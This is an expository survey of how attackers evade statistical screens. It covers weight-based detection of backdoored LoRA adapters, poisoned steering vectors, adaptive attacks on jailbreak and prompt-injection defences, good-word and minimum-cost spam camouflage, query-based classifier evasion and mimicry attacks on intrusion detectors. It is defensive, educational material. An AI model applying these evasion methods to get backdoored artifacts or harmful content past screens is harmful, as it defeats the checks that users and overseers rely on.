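# How attackers evade statistical screens for learned models and their artifacts

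## What a statistical screen does and what it means to evade one

A statistical screen is a rule that computes a score from measurable features of an object and rejects the object if the score crosses a threshold. Mail providers run such screens on messages, network operators on traffic, and antivirus companies on programs. More recently, researchers have built them for artifacts, meaning learned objects that people share or submit, such as a model, a small add-on to a model, or a participant's contribution to joint training. A screen takes little computation and can be applied before anyone runs the object, but its rule is fixed, so attackers can look for ways around it. Evasion means changing a harmful object so that it passes the screen and still does harm.

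### Score, threshold and error

A feature map $\phi$ turns an object $x$ into a list of numbers, and a scoring function $s$ turns that list into a single number. The screen rejects $x$ if $s(\phi(x)) \ge \tau$, where $\tau$ is the threshold.

Adapters make a good worked example. An adapter, in the common form known as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is a small set of weight changes that a user adds to a fixed base model to fit it to some task. A dishonest maker can train a backdoor into one: hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger turns up in the input. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, built a screen that looks for backdoors in the weight changes themselves. They took the changes to four matrices in one layer of the model and computed five numbers for each:

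- the largest singular value (singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of several perpendicular directions);
- the overall size of the change;
- the largest singular value's share of the total;
- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few of them dominate;
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries dwarf the rest.

That makes twenty features per adapter. The researchers expected a backdoor to concentrate the change in few directions because it is a simple rule from trigger to response. A logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of the features into a score between 0 and 1. The researchers set the threshold $\tau$ a quarter of the way from the highest score among harmless validation adapters to the lowest score among poisoned ones. For Llama-3.2-3B adapters, $\tau$ was 0.389.

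The scores of harmless and harmful objects usually overlap. Suppose four harmless objects score 0.1, 0.2, 0.45 and 0.6, and four harmful ones score 0.4, 0.55, 0.8 and 0.9. With $\tau = 0.5$, the screen makes one false positive (it rejects the harmless object at 0.6) and one false negative (it accepts the harmful object at 0.4). Lowering $\tau$ to 0.35 removes the false negative but adds a second false positive. Raising it to 0.7 gives two false negatives and no false positives. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, so reducing both requires a better score. A common measure of the score that doesn't depend on the threshold is the AUC, the probability that a random harmful object scores higher than a random harmless one. In this example, the harmful object scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.81. Random guessing would give 0.5.

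Where to put $\tau$ depends on what each mistake costs. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, who treated spam filtering as a game between filter and spammer, wrote this down. Let $U(a,b)$ be the value to the defender of deciding $a$ when the truth is $b$, with + for harmful and − for harmless. The filter should reject a message when the odds that it is harmful exceed

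$$\frac{U(-,-) - U(+,-)}{U(+,+) - U(-,+)}.$$

Suppose a spam filter gains 1 point for each correct decision, loses 1 for letting a spam message through and loses 9 for rejecting a genuine one. It should then reject a message only if the message is more than (1 + 9)/(1 + 1) = 5 times as likely to be spam as genuine.

A threshold generally carries over only to objects like the ones used to set it, even when the underlying score separates poisoned from clean objects well. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, found a weight statistic that separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly at each of three ranks (the rank sets how many independent directions the weight changes can use). But the threshold that worked at rank 16 caught nothing at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. The fix is easy in this case, since an adapter's configuration file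 states its rank and the defender can keep one threshold per rank.

### Why the screening has to be cheap

Two other kinds of artifact matter here besides adapters. One is the steering vector, a list of numbers that a user adds to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour without retraining. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to take the model's average activation over texts that show some attribute, such as Spanish output, and subtract the average over texts that lack it. Public hubs already host ready-made vectors for popular open models, and llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models locally, loads one with a single command-line option.

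Participants in federated learning submit model updates. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines federated learning as joint training in which clients communicate with a server that combines their updates into one model. The server has to assess each update before combining it, normally without access to the data used to produce it.

Hubs have a large number of models to screen. Hugging Face (2026), which runs a large public hub, counted more than 2 million public models in 2025. According to theCUBE Research's *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (2026), which draws on other people's studies, public model repositories grew from 2.43 to 2.96 million between January and August 2026, a net gain of more than 2,000 a day. Running each new artifact on a good range of inputs would take far more computation than reading its weights, and it might not help, because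 only the attacker knows the trigger. Lelle also tried test prompts, which exposed every poisoned adapter when some prompts shared words with the trigger and 83 to 87 percent when none did, with no false positives in either case.

Even a small error rate also produces many errors when a screen checks many uploads. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their screen on 50 harmless adapters per model family, and it flagged none of them. Zero out of 50 is still statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of almost 6 percent. At that rate, a screen checking 2,000 uploads a day would wrongly reject more than a hundred of them, and quite possibly none of that day's uploads would contain a backdoor.

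### Resemblance to harm and distance from normal

Some screens reject whatever resembles a known threat. Hugging Face's Picklescan is a simple example. It searches pickle files, which can carry executable code along with model weights, for functions on a list of dangerous ones. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes a security researcher who objects that such lists do not adapt as threats change. They can also flag harmless files, since code inside model weights is not always malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page notes.

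Other screens reject objects that differ too much from a description of normal ones. In the simplest version, the score is the distance $\lVert \phi(x) - \mu \rVert$ between an object's features $\phi(x)$ and the average $\mu$ for harmless examples. Such a screen can catch attacks that nobody has catalogued, but it also rejects harmless objects that are unusual. According to NIST, anomaly detection is particularly difficult because it needs very low rates of both false positives and false negatives.

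The attacker's job differs between the two. Against a list of known harms it is enough to get away from the list, and any unlisted region of feature space will do, ordinary or not. Against a model of normality the attacker has to move towards the harmless objects, into a region that the defender picked. (The adapter screen above sits somewhere between, since its makers fitted it to examples of both classes.)

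For vectors, the natural measure of resemblance is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(v, r) = \frac{v \cdot r}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert r \rVert}.$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose $r = (1, 0)$ is a known-bad direction, meaning the defender has already linked it to harmful behaviour, and someone submits $v = (3, 4)$. The length of $v$ is $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, so its cosine with $r$ is 3/5 = 0.6. A similarity cap with $\tau = 0.1$ rejects any vector whose cosine with $r$ exceeds 0.1, so it rejects $v$. If the submitter keeps the second coordinate at 4, they have to reduce the first from 3 to about 0.4 to pass, which removes most of the vector's component along $r$.

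However, an attacker can also pass the screen by making the sideways push much larger. The vector (4, 40) has a cosine of just under 0.1 with $r$, so it passes, even though it pushes further along $r$ than the original did. Cosine ignores length, so a cap on cosine also needs a limit on length, or another check that would detect a sideways push ten times the usual size.

Angles of 60 or 70 degrees are unremarkable in two dimensions, but in a space of 4,096 dimensions, a typical width for a mid-sized language model, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero. Real activations are not random, so this is only a rough guide, but it explains how a defender can set a cosine cap as low as 0.1 without rejecting most of what comes in.

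### What the attacker knows and has to keep

NIST sorts attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows all of it, including any defence, and can privately compute a candidate's score as often as needed. A black-box attacker can only submit objects and see the response. If the response is a score, it shows whether a change helped. A bare accept or reject is harder to work with, but according to NIST, recent black-box methods typically evade a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker who gets no response at all can train a substitute screen, evade that, and hope that the same object evades the real one. Many grey-box cases fall between white-box and black-box. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), for instance, the attacker knows a defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules but not its weights, and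 gets up to ten rounds of trial against it.

An attacker on a model hub can learn a good deal about the screen, because researchers tend to publish their detectors with code and hubs publish their verdicts. According to *Malware Scanning*, Hugging Face scans every file at each commit and marks it as safe or infected, which in effect gives the attacker an accept-or-reject answer for each upload. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) follows the older practice in computer security of assuming an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that a good result reflects the defence rather than the attacker's ignorance.

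Knowledge is only half of the attacker's position. The other half is what has to survive the changes. The harmful effect must, obviously, and often an advertised benign function too. Lelle's attacker wants an adapter that scores like an honest one on its stated task and responds reliably to the trigger. Aidakhmetov and colleagues imagine a careful user who recomputes a steering vector from its source texts, reads those texts, and tries the vector on harmless prompts, so the attacker has to get past all of that as well. In general form, the attacker looks for an object $x'$ that solves

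$$\max_{x'} \; H(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(\phi(x')) < \tau, \quad B(x') \ge b,$$

where $H$ is attack strength (how much of the intended harm the attack achieves), $B$ is performance on the advertised function and $b$ is the least that users will put up with.

A screen can be worth having even if some attacks always get past it, provided those attacks are weak. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect that an attacker could make a backdoor harder for their screen to detect by spreading the malicious change more evenly across the weights, but that this would make the backdoor less effective. They did not measure the loss of effectiveness, and they call robustness to such attackers an open problem.

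### Testing against an attacker who responds

The same screen made no mistakes on held-out adapters, 50 harmless and 50 poisoned for each of three model families. This is a static test: the attacks were fixed before the screen was tested on them. Its error rate estimates the error rate on further draws from the same source, in this case adapters with one of two kinds of trigger and 1, 3 or 5 percent of poisoned training data. An attacker is not limited to that source and needs only one object that satisfies the constraints above. Even if the screen catches every past attack, there may be a large region where harmful objects score below $\tau$, and the test set will contain nothing from that region if no earlier attacker had a reason to look there.

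In an adaptive test, the attacker knows or learns how the defence works and designs the attack around it. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences of language models against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what it should refuse) and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that the model reads). Most of these defences originally had reported attack success rates (ASR, the share of attempts that succeed) near zero, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90 percent for most of the 12.

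Other measurements show smaller gaps. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the highest attack success rate against each defence, averaged over defences on one model, rose from 21.7 percent with fixed attacks to 41.8 percent with adaptive ones. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports a guard that kept a fixed jailbreak's success rate near zero but failed in roughly one episode in three once the attacker adapted. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) describes a privacy attack in which the attacker tries to infer which data went into training. Removing certain tell-tale tokens cut the attacker's AUC to 0.548, close to guessing, but switching to a different statistic raised it to 0.694.

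None of these four works tested a screen on shared weights, so their percentages don't transfer to adapters or steering vectors. But the lesson that one has to measure how much an attacker gains by adapting to each screen still applies. The gain can be small. When Aidakhmetov and colleagues had an attacker optimise under a similarity cap on steering vectors, very little of the attack survived.

Evasion differs from ordinary drift because attackers change what they do in response to the screen. Ordinary drift has causes unrelated to the screen, as when shops start newsletters, programmers switch compilers, or adapter makers move to higher ranks. Retraining on recent examples often copes with such drift, because the data would have changed in the same way under a different screen. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that learning methods built for drift allow data to change over time but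 not in response to the classifier. A team that retrains its spam filter every week on last week's spam is fitting it to messages written to evade the previous filter.

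## Spam filters and the cheapest change that gets a message through

Around 2000, most spam filters used hand-written patterns tuned to each user's mail. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering*, tested a classifier that instead learns from messages people have already sorted. They thought it could work because spam is almost a genre of its own and often covers topics that legitimate mail rarely mentions. By 2004, according to Dalvi and colleagues, this kind of classifier was the de facto standard. Spammers had already started adding innocent words to their messages and breaking up telltale ones with punctuation.

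### Adding up the words

A naive Bayes filter estimates how often each word occurs in spam and how often it occurs in legitimate mail. It treats the words as independent of one another within each class (this is the naive part), so the probability of a whole message is a product of word probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$LO(x) = \log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})} + \sum_i \log\frac{P(x_i \mid \text{spam})}{P(x_i \mid \text{legit})}.$$

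The filter rejects the message if this total, the log-odds, exceeds a threshold. In effect, each word has a fixed weight, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail.

With natural logarithms, a word that is 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds 3.0 to the total, and a word that is three times as common in legitimate mail subtracts 1.1. Three such legitimate words more than cancel the spam word, even if they are unrelated to the rest of the message. The spammer can therefore leave the sales pitch intact and add a few stray words at the bottom, which a reader can skip.

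How well this works depends on the sizes of the weights. The review *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) reports that Paul Graham, an early advocate of statistical filters, played down the danger because even one word like "viagra" is hard to outweigh.

### Testing good words

Wittel and Wu (2004), in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, started with a very short spam message advertising a spyware remover. They added between 10 and 400 random words to it, made 1,000 versions at each length, and ran them through two filters, SpamBayes and CRM114. When the added words were 100 from a list of common English words, SpamBayes classified 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate and the other 57 as unsure. It classified none as legitimate when the 100 words came from a dictionary, and 400 dictionary words got only 858 versions through. Training SpamBayes on the original spam message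 helped a little, reducing the 943 to 735.

CRM114 caught every version of the message, and adding common words tended to raise the message's spam score. So the attack worked against only one of the two filters, and Wittel and Wu tried it on only one message, which had very few words for the added ones to outweigh.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, ran a much larger test. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, a form of logistic regression that also adds up word weights but chooses them to separate the two classes as well as possible. Lowd and Meek set both thresholds so that the filters rejected 10 percent of legitimate mail. That rate is high, though they attributed some of it to users mislabelling messages. When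 they tried 5 percent, the filters were easier to evade, because a more lenient threshold means an attacker has to lower a spam message's score by less to get it through.

They then worked out how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through. In their passive attacks, the attacker has no access to the filter and guesses which words to add, using public text such as news articles and old newsgroup posts. In their active attacks, the attacker sends test messages and sees which get through. The table gives the best result for each way of picking words.

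| How the attacker picks words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| Most frequent words in ordinary English | 898 words | 845 words |
| Words frequent in ordinary English but rare in spam | 112 words | 149 words |
| First good words found with test messages | 59 words (3,083 tests) | 20 words (4,262 tests) |
| Best good words found with test messages | 29 words (61,982 tests) | 9 words (68,987 tests) |

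Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so much spam already contained them. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) reported from this study that random or common words were ineffective against a naive Bayes filter. That's true, but an attacker without access to the filter can do much better by also looking at spam, which is easy to get. Comparing ordinary text with spam cuts the number of words needed from around 900 to little more than 100. The article also describes other researchers' proposal to treat easily guessed words as neutral, but the filter then loses whatever accuracy those words provided.

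The maximum entropy filter was more accurate than the naive Bayes filter, with 31 percent fewer false negatives at the same false-positive rate, but it was much easier to beat for an attacker who could send test messages. It gave some words very large weights. The most legitimate-looking word alone provided 63 percent of what the median blocked spam needed to get through, compared with 13 percent for naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek trained another version with a stronger penalty on large weights. Attackers then needed 60 to 100 percent more words, but this version was still easier to evade than naive Bayes.

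The spammer's business determines whether tens of thousands of test messages are worth sending. Lowd and Meek suggest that sending 100,000 would be reasonable to get 10 million messages past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

Retraining was the defence that worked in this experiment. Adding good words to the spam in the test set made the naive Bayes filter block 63 to 87 percent less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter over 99 percent less. After retraining on examples of the modified spam, both filters blocked about as much spam as they originally had. But the attacker kept using the old word list, so the experiment only tested the retrained filters against an attack that had not adapted to them.

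### The minimum-cost camouflage

Counting changed words is a crude way to measure how much an evasion hurts a spammer, because deleting the product's name does more harm than adding "regards" at the end. Dalvi and colleagues therefore gave each possible change its own cost and looked for the set of changes with the lowest total cost that gets the message through.

They define the gap of a message as its log-odds minus the threshold:

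$$\text{gap}(x) = LO(x) - LT,$$

where $LT$ is the logarithm of the odds threshold that follows from the defender's utilities. A message with a positive gap is one that the filter rejects. Each possible change $j$ has a gain $g_j$, the amount by which it lowers the log-odds, and a cost $w_j$ to the spammer. Let $\delta_j$ be 1 if the spammer makes change $j$ and 0 if not. The spammer's problem is then

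$$\min \sum_j w_j \delta_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j g_j \delta_j \ge \text{gap}(x), \quad \delta_j \in \{0,1\},$$

with the further condition that each feature can take only one new value. This is an integer program, because each change is either made in full or not at all. Dalvi and colleagues call its solution the minimum cost camouflage of the message.

Suppose a message has a gap of 3.0 and the spammer is considering four changes:

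| Change | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "free" | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Rewrite the subject line | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Add "minutes" | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Add "attached" | 1.0 | 0.6 |

No single change reaches the required gain of 3.0. Deleting "free" and adding "minutes" gains 3.2 and costs 1.5. Deleting "free" and adding "attached" gains exactly 3.0 but costs 1.6, and deleting "free" and rewriting the subject line costs 2.5. The remaining pairs gain less than 3.0, and every set of three changes costs more than 1.5, so the minimum cost is 1.5.

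Taking the changes in order of gain per unit of cost does not always give the spammer the lowest total cost. It works here, where "minutes" (2.4 per unit) comes first and "free" (2.0 per unit) comes next. But if the gap were 1.9, the same rule would still choose both, at a cost of 1.5, when deleting "free" alone would do for 1.0. Finding the lowest-cost set of changes is a version of the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. In practice, this difficulty gives the filter little protection. Dalvi and colleagues get as close to the best answer as they like by rounding the gains to a grid and solving the rounded problem exactly, and when every added word costs the same, taking the strongest words first is optimal.

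The spammer changes a message only if the minimum cost of getting it through is less than the gain from evading the filter. A camouflage that costs 1.5 is worthwhile if the gain is 2.0, but if the gain is 1.2, the spammer does better to leave the message as it is and let the filter block it. As Dalvi and colleagues point out, no spammer would modify a message so much that it no longer helped to sell the product.

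A quick calculation can also show that some messages are not worth changing. The best change in the example closes 2.4 of the gap per unit of cost, so closing a gap of 3.0 must cost at least 3.0/2.4 = 1.25. A spammer who would gain less than that from getting the message through can give up on it without solving the integer program.

A filter can therefore work by making the gap so large, or the useful changes so damaging to the attack, that most spam isn't worth disguising. For spam, the damage is lost selling power, although Dalvi and colleagues had to use rough stand-ins for it in their experiments, such as the number of added words.

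### A filter that expects the camouflage

A filter that knows the spammer's costs can work backwards. Given an incoming message $x'$, it looks for spam messages whose cheapest camouflage would be exactly $x'$ and adds up their probabilities. In the formula of Dalvi and colleagues, the probability of receiving $x'$ as spam becomes

$$P_A(x' \mid \text{spam}) = \sum_{x \ne x',\; A(x) = x'} P(x \mid \text{spam}) + I(x')\,P(x' \mid \text{spam}),$$

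where $A(x)$ is what the spammer turns $x$ into. The factor $I(x')$ is 1 if the spammer would have sent $x'$ unchanged, either because the ordinary filter accepts it or because disguising it costs too much. Otherwise it is 0. The probability of receiving $x'$ as legitimate mail stays the same, since honest senders don't disguise anything.

Suppose that spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and that a message has a probability of 0.0001 among spam and 0.001 among legitimate mail. An ordinary filter puts the odds of spam at 1 to 10 and accepts the message. Suppose also that the spam messages whose easiest disguise is this message have a total probability of 0.02 among spam. A filter that includes them puts the odds at 0.0201 to 0.001, or about 20 to 1, and rejects the message if its threshold is 5 to 1.

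The same reasoning can also clear a message $x'$ that the ordinary filter would reject. If a spammer could easily have disguised $x'$, they would have done so, so the lack of disguise is evidence that the message is legitimate.

Adding up the probabilities of every possible original would take far too long, so Dalvi and colleagues used a lower bound that counts only originals that differ from $x'$ in a single feature. They found that it worked well.

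Their main experiments used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. They set the value of evading the filter at 20 units and tried three kinds of spammer. One could add words at 1 unit each, another paid 0.1 units per added character, and a third could replace words with synonyms from a dictionary at 1 unit each. These are the numbers of spam messages, out of 481, that got through when rejecting a legitimate message cost the defender ten times as much as missing a spam message:

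| What the spammer does | Ordinary naive Bayes | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | Not reported |
| Adds words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds words, paying by the character | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding 20 words got every spam message past the ordinary filter. The adversary-aware filter missed about as much spam as the ordinary filter had missed before the attack. The ordinary filter wrongly rejected two legitimate messages, while the adversary-aware filter wrongly rejected none in the two word-adding scenarios and one in the synonym scenario. On a second collection, in which spam outnumbered legitimate mail, the attack made the ordinary filter's total utility negative, meaning that its errors subtracted more than its correct decisions added.

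The experiment that produced these impressive numbers favored the defender. The filter knew the spammer's costs and budget, and the spammer always chose the optimal camouflage against an ordinary naive Bayes filter, unaware that the real filter was different. Lowd and Meek, in their paper on good words, called these assumptions unrealistic. A spammer who added two more words than necessary, or picked slightly worse ones, would send messages that aren't the optimal camouflage for any original spam.

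Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter take turns. In each round, the spammer fitted a naive Bayes model to the current filter's decisions and used it to choose the best words, and then the filter adapted. The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its average utility kept switching between two values. Words that worked in one round turned up in so much spam that they stopped being useful, so the spammer dropped them. After a round in which spam didn't contain them, they looked legitimate again. In later game models, researchers look for a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change.

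### When the filter says only yes or no

The camouflage calculation requires the weights, and spammers don't usually have those. They can, however, open an account with the mail provider, send messages to it and see what arrives. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how close this gets them to the cheapest evasion. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter rejects and one that it accepts, and can submit any further message to learn which of the two happens to it. The attacker also has an ideal message $x^a$, the one that would sell best, and pays for each departure from it:

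$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|.$$

The attacker tries to find an accepted message whose cost is at most $k$ times the lowest possible. An attack counts as efficient if its number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features, which rules out trying every combination.

For a linear filter whose features can take any value, Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can efficiently get as close to the lowest cost as desired. The attacker needs to change only the feature that has the most effect for its cost. Suppose a message's total must drop by 6 to pass. If one unit of feature A lowers the total by 2 and costs 1, and one unit of feature B lowers it by 3 and costs 2, then changing A alone costs 3, changing B alone costs 4, and any mixture falls in between. The attacker can estimate which feature is best from accept-or-reject answers, because the further a feature has to move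 before the answer changes, the smaller its weight.

Words are different because the filter checks only whether each one is in the message. Adding the same word again has no effect, so a disguise usually needs several words. Lowd and Meek also showed that it is NP-complete to determine whether a given word can ever change the filter's verdict on a message. Suppose every word has a whole-number weight except one, which has a weight of 0.5, and the threshold is also a whole number. That one word makes a difference only if the weights of some combination of the other words add up to exactly the threshold. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the subset-sum problem, which has no known fast solution.

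This protects the defender only against someone who wants to learn the entire filter. A spammer has no use for a word that never changes a verdict. Lowd and Meek proved that, if every word change counts equally, a polynomial number of queries is enough to find a disguise that changes at most twice as many words as necessary.

The proof uses a counting argument. Suppose the current disguise changes 11 words, and the filter would reject the message if the spammer undid any one of those changes. Suppose also that 5 other changes would be enough. Any 10 of the 11 changes fail to close the gap, so if they are split into five pairs, at least one pair contributes less than a fifth of it. The 5 other changes together close the whole gap, so at least one of them contributes a fifth or more. Replacing the weak pair with that one change keeps the message acceptable and saves a word. Such an exchange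 always exists as long as the disguise is more than twice as long as necessary.

In tests on the same Hotmail data, the results were better than the guarantee. With a vocabulary of 23,000 dictionary words, the median disguise changed 23 words for the naive Bayes filter and 10 for the maximum entropy filter. More than half of the disguises were within 17 percent of the smallest possible change, and the worst was 50 percent above it. Disguising a single message took a median of 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy. Limiting the search to the 1,000 most common words reduced these medians to 25,000 and 10,000, but increased the median disguise to 34 and 12 words. These figures leave out the 16 percent of runs against naive Bayes, and 28 percent against maximum entropy, in which the search failed at the start because swapping words in the message body revealed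 no useful words. Lowd and Meek expected that an attacker could usually get around this by starting from a different pair of messages.

### Screens with curved boundaries

A linear filter divides the space of possible messages with a flat boundary, but many other screens have curved boundaries. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the theory to every screen whose rejected region or accepted region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

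An anomaly detector that accepts everything within a certain distance of the average is one example, since the accepted region is a ball. A cap on cosine similarity to a known-bad direction $r$ is another, at least when the limit is positive, because the rejected vectors form a cone around $r$.

The number of queries needed to learn the exact shape of a general convex region can grow exponentially with the number of features. Nelson and colleagues showed that the attacker can skip this and search directly for an object that the screen accepts and that needs little change. Suppose the rejected region is convex and the attacker measures the total change as a weighted sum of the changes to individual features. To find out whether a total change of $C$ is enough to get through, the attacker only has to test the $2D$ objects made by putting all of $C$ into one of the $D$ features, upwards or downwards.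 If the screen rejects all of them, then by convexity it also rejects every mixture of them, which includes every object with a smaller total change. The attacker can then try a higher $C$, or a lower one if a test object gets through, and narrow down the minimum.

Suppose there are 1,000 features and the attacker initially knows only that the minimum cost is between 1 and 1,000. Getting within 10 percent of it takes 7 rounds of at most 2,000 queries each, or at most 14,000 in total. Nelson and colleagues also give a refined version that needs fewer queries, and they prove that any method needs at least about one query per feature in the worst case.

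If the accepted region is convex, a randomised search is efficient for any convex measure of the size of the change. If the rejected region is convex instead and the change is measured by straight-line distance, the attacker may need exponentially many queries. The same screen can therefore be easy to evade with a small change under one measure and very hard under another.

All of this assumes that the screen stays fixed, that the attacker knows which features it uses, and that the attacker can submit any combination of feature values. In email, some combinations don't correspond to any message that someone could write. Nelson and colleagues also ignore the need for secrecy. Their queries are all variations on the attacker's real message, so an observant provider could fairly easily guess what was going on.

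### Filters and spam in the age of language models

Language models process words in order and in context, so a list of irrelevant words might affect them less. Tang and Li (2025) tested this in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, using filters built on two small models, GPT-2 (2019) and BERT (2018). Without an attack, the fully trained filters missed between 1 and 3 percent of the spam in two email collections. Tang and Li searched for good words using a much simpler classifier, a support vector machine trained on word frequencies, rather than by querying the language models, and then tried the same words on the language models. They found 11 words for one collection, mostly names from the company whose emails it contains, and 23 for the other.

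The filters missed all of the spam when the words were at the beginning. When the words came after the first sentence, the filters missed 27 to 47 percent, or 38 to 53 percent if the words were turned into grammatical sentences. Putting the words at the end had much less effect, and the filters missed 1 to 12 percent.

Tang and Li attribute this to the way early context influences how a language model processes what follows. Their filters read only the first 32 tokens of each message (a token is a word or a piece of one), which may be a simpler explanation. A couple of dozen unusual words at the beginning could fill most or all of that space and leave little or no room for the spam itself, while the filter would never read words at the end of a long message. The limit could also partly explain the results for words placed after the first sentence. The experiment shows that good words found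 on one classifier can get spam past a very different one, but it would take a test with longer inputs to tell how much of the effect comes from the words themselves.

Tang and Li also point out that the most effective position has the biggest drawback for the spammer. A reader who opens a message and finds a string of unrelated names at the top will probably delete it.

In the synonym experiment of Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer could replace at most 20 words. A spammer with a language model can reword the whole message at once and keep the pitch intact, so the number of changed words hardly matters any more. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites an earlier study in which Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and Proofpoint became substantially less accurate when a language model rephrased the messages. Classical classifiers of the kind discussed above also did worse.

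*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) gives a likely reason. When a language model wrote phishing messages (which try to trick the reader into giving up passwords or money), they had a higher cosine similarity to legitimate mail than older phishing messages did. They are closer to normal mail overall, whereas a good-word attack adds only enough normal words to change the filter's decision. This similarity doesn't show that a filter will accept them, because it can still use the remaining differences.

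Even simple classifiers can catch a good share of phishing emails written by language models. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025) reports scores between 67 and 80 percent for logistic regression and a support vector machine on 88 phishing emails written by ChatGPT and Llama. The researchers had generated about 300 emails but discarded those that weren't convincing phishing, which they attribute partly to the models' tendency to avoid writing it. The test therefore covers a small sample of fixed messages. A spammer who could try several wordings against the filter would presumably do better.

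Some mail systems now leave the decision to a language-model agent, which can fail because of its system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever runs the agent. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) found that such agents can miss more than 97 percent of phishing emails with the worst system prompt the researchers found. People fall for roughly 9 to 20 percent in controlled simulations. The 97 percent figure is a worst case over the defender's own settings, with the emails unchanged.

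## Intrusion detectors and attacks that imitate normal activity

An intrusion detector monitors a computer or network for break-ins. Some detectors look for signatures, which are patterns taken from known attacks, but an attacker can usually evade them by varying the attack a little. Detectors also have to catch attacks that nobody has seen before, so many learn only a profile of normal activity and measure how far new activity departs from it.

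### Short sequences of system calls

A program makes a system call whenever it needs the operating system to do something, such as open a file or start another program. Forrest and colleagues proposed a detector that records every sequence of six consecutive calls a program makes while nobody is attacking it. The detector then counts any later sequences that aren't in the record.

*Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) studied a later version called pH, which also slows the program down. pH delays each call by $2^m$ time units, where $m$ is the number of unfamiliar runs in the last 128 calls. Four unfamiliar runs delay a call by 16 units, and twenty delay it by more than a million.

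Suppose a simpler detector records pairs of consecutive calls, and a program normally produces the sequence open, read, write, close, open, read, close. The record contains open–read, read–write, write–close, close–open and read–close. An attacker who has taken over the program wants to open the password file and write to it. The pair open–write isn't in the record, so the detector would flag it. But if the attacker inserts an unnecessary read between the two calls, the pairs become open–read and read–write, which are both in the record, so the detector doesn't flag them.

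Wagner and Soto called this a mimicry attack. Let $A$ be the set of call sequences that the detector accepts, and let $M$ be the set of sequences that achieve the attacker's goal. A mimicry attack exists exactly when

$$A \cap M \neq \emptyset.$$

Whether this kind of detector accepts a call depends only on that call and the previous five, so a finite-state machine that stores the previous five calls can represent $A$, the set of sequences the detector accepts. Another finite-state machine can represent $M$, the set of sequences that contain the harmful calls in order, with any number of irrelevant calls between them. Standard methods can find a sequence that both machines accept, or show that there is none, in polynomial time. Wagner and Soto's searches took less than a second.

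The attacker had many irrelevant calls to choose from, because almost all detectors of the time ignored a call's arguments and result, and so could not distinguish a failed call from a successful one. Wagner and Soto found that nearly every system call could serve as filler.

Wagner and Soto trained pH on a file-transfer server during two days of large downloads and picked an existing attack program more or less at random. pH detected the original attack. Their first search for a disguised version found nothing, because three of the system calls the attack needed could not be reached through pH's record of normal behavior. They then changed the attack's goal from giving the intruder an interactive command line with full privileges to adding a hidden administrator account to the password file. The new goal takes eight calls, and the search found a sequence of about 135 calls that contains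 them and has no runs missing from the record. They didn't build a working attack from this sequence, but they confirmed with a separate program that it matched the record completely.

The profile forced the attacker to give up the interactive command line, but the attacker could still achieve another goal that was about as harmful. Making pH stricter wouldn't have helped, since the disguised sequence had no mismatches to count.

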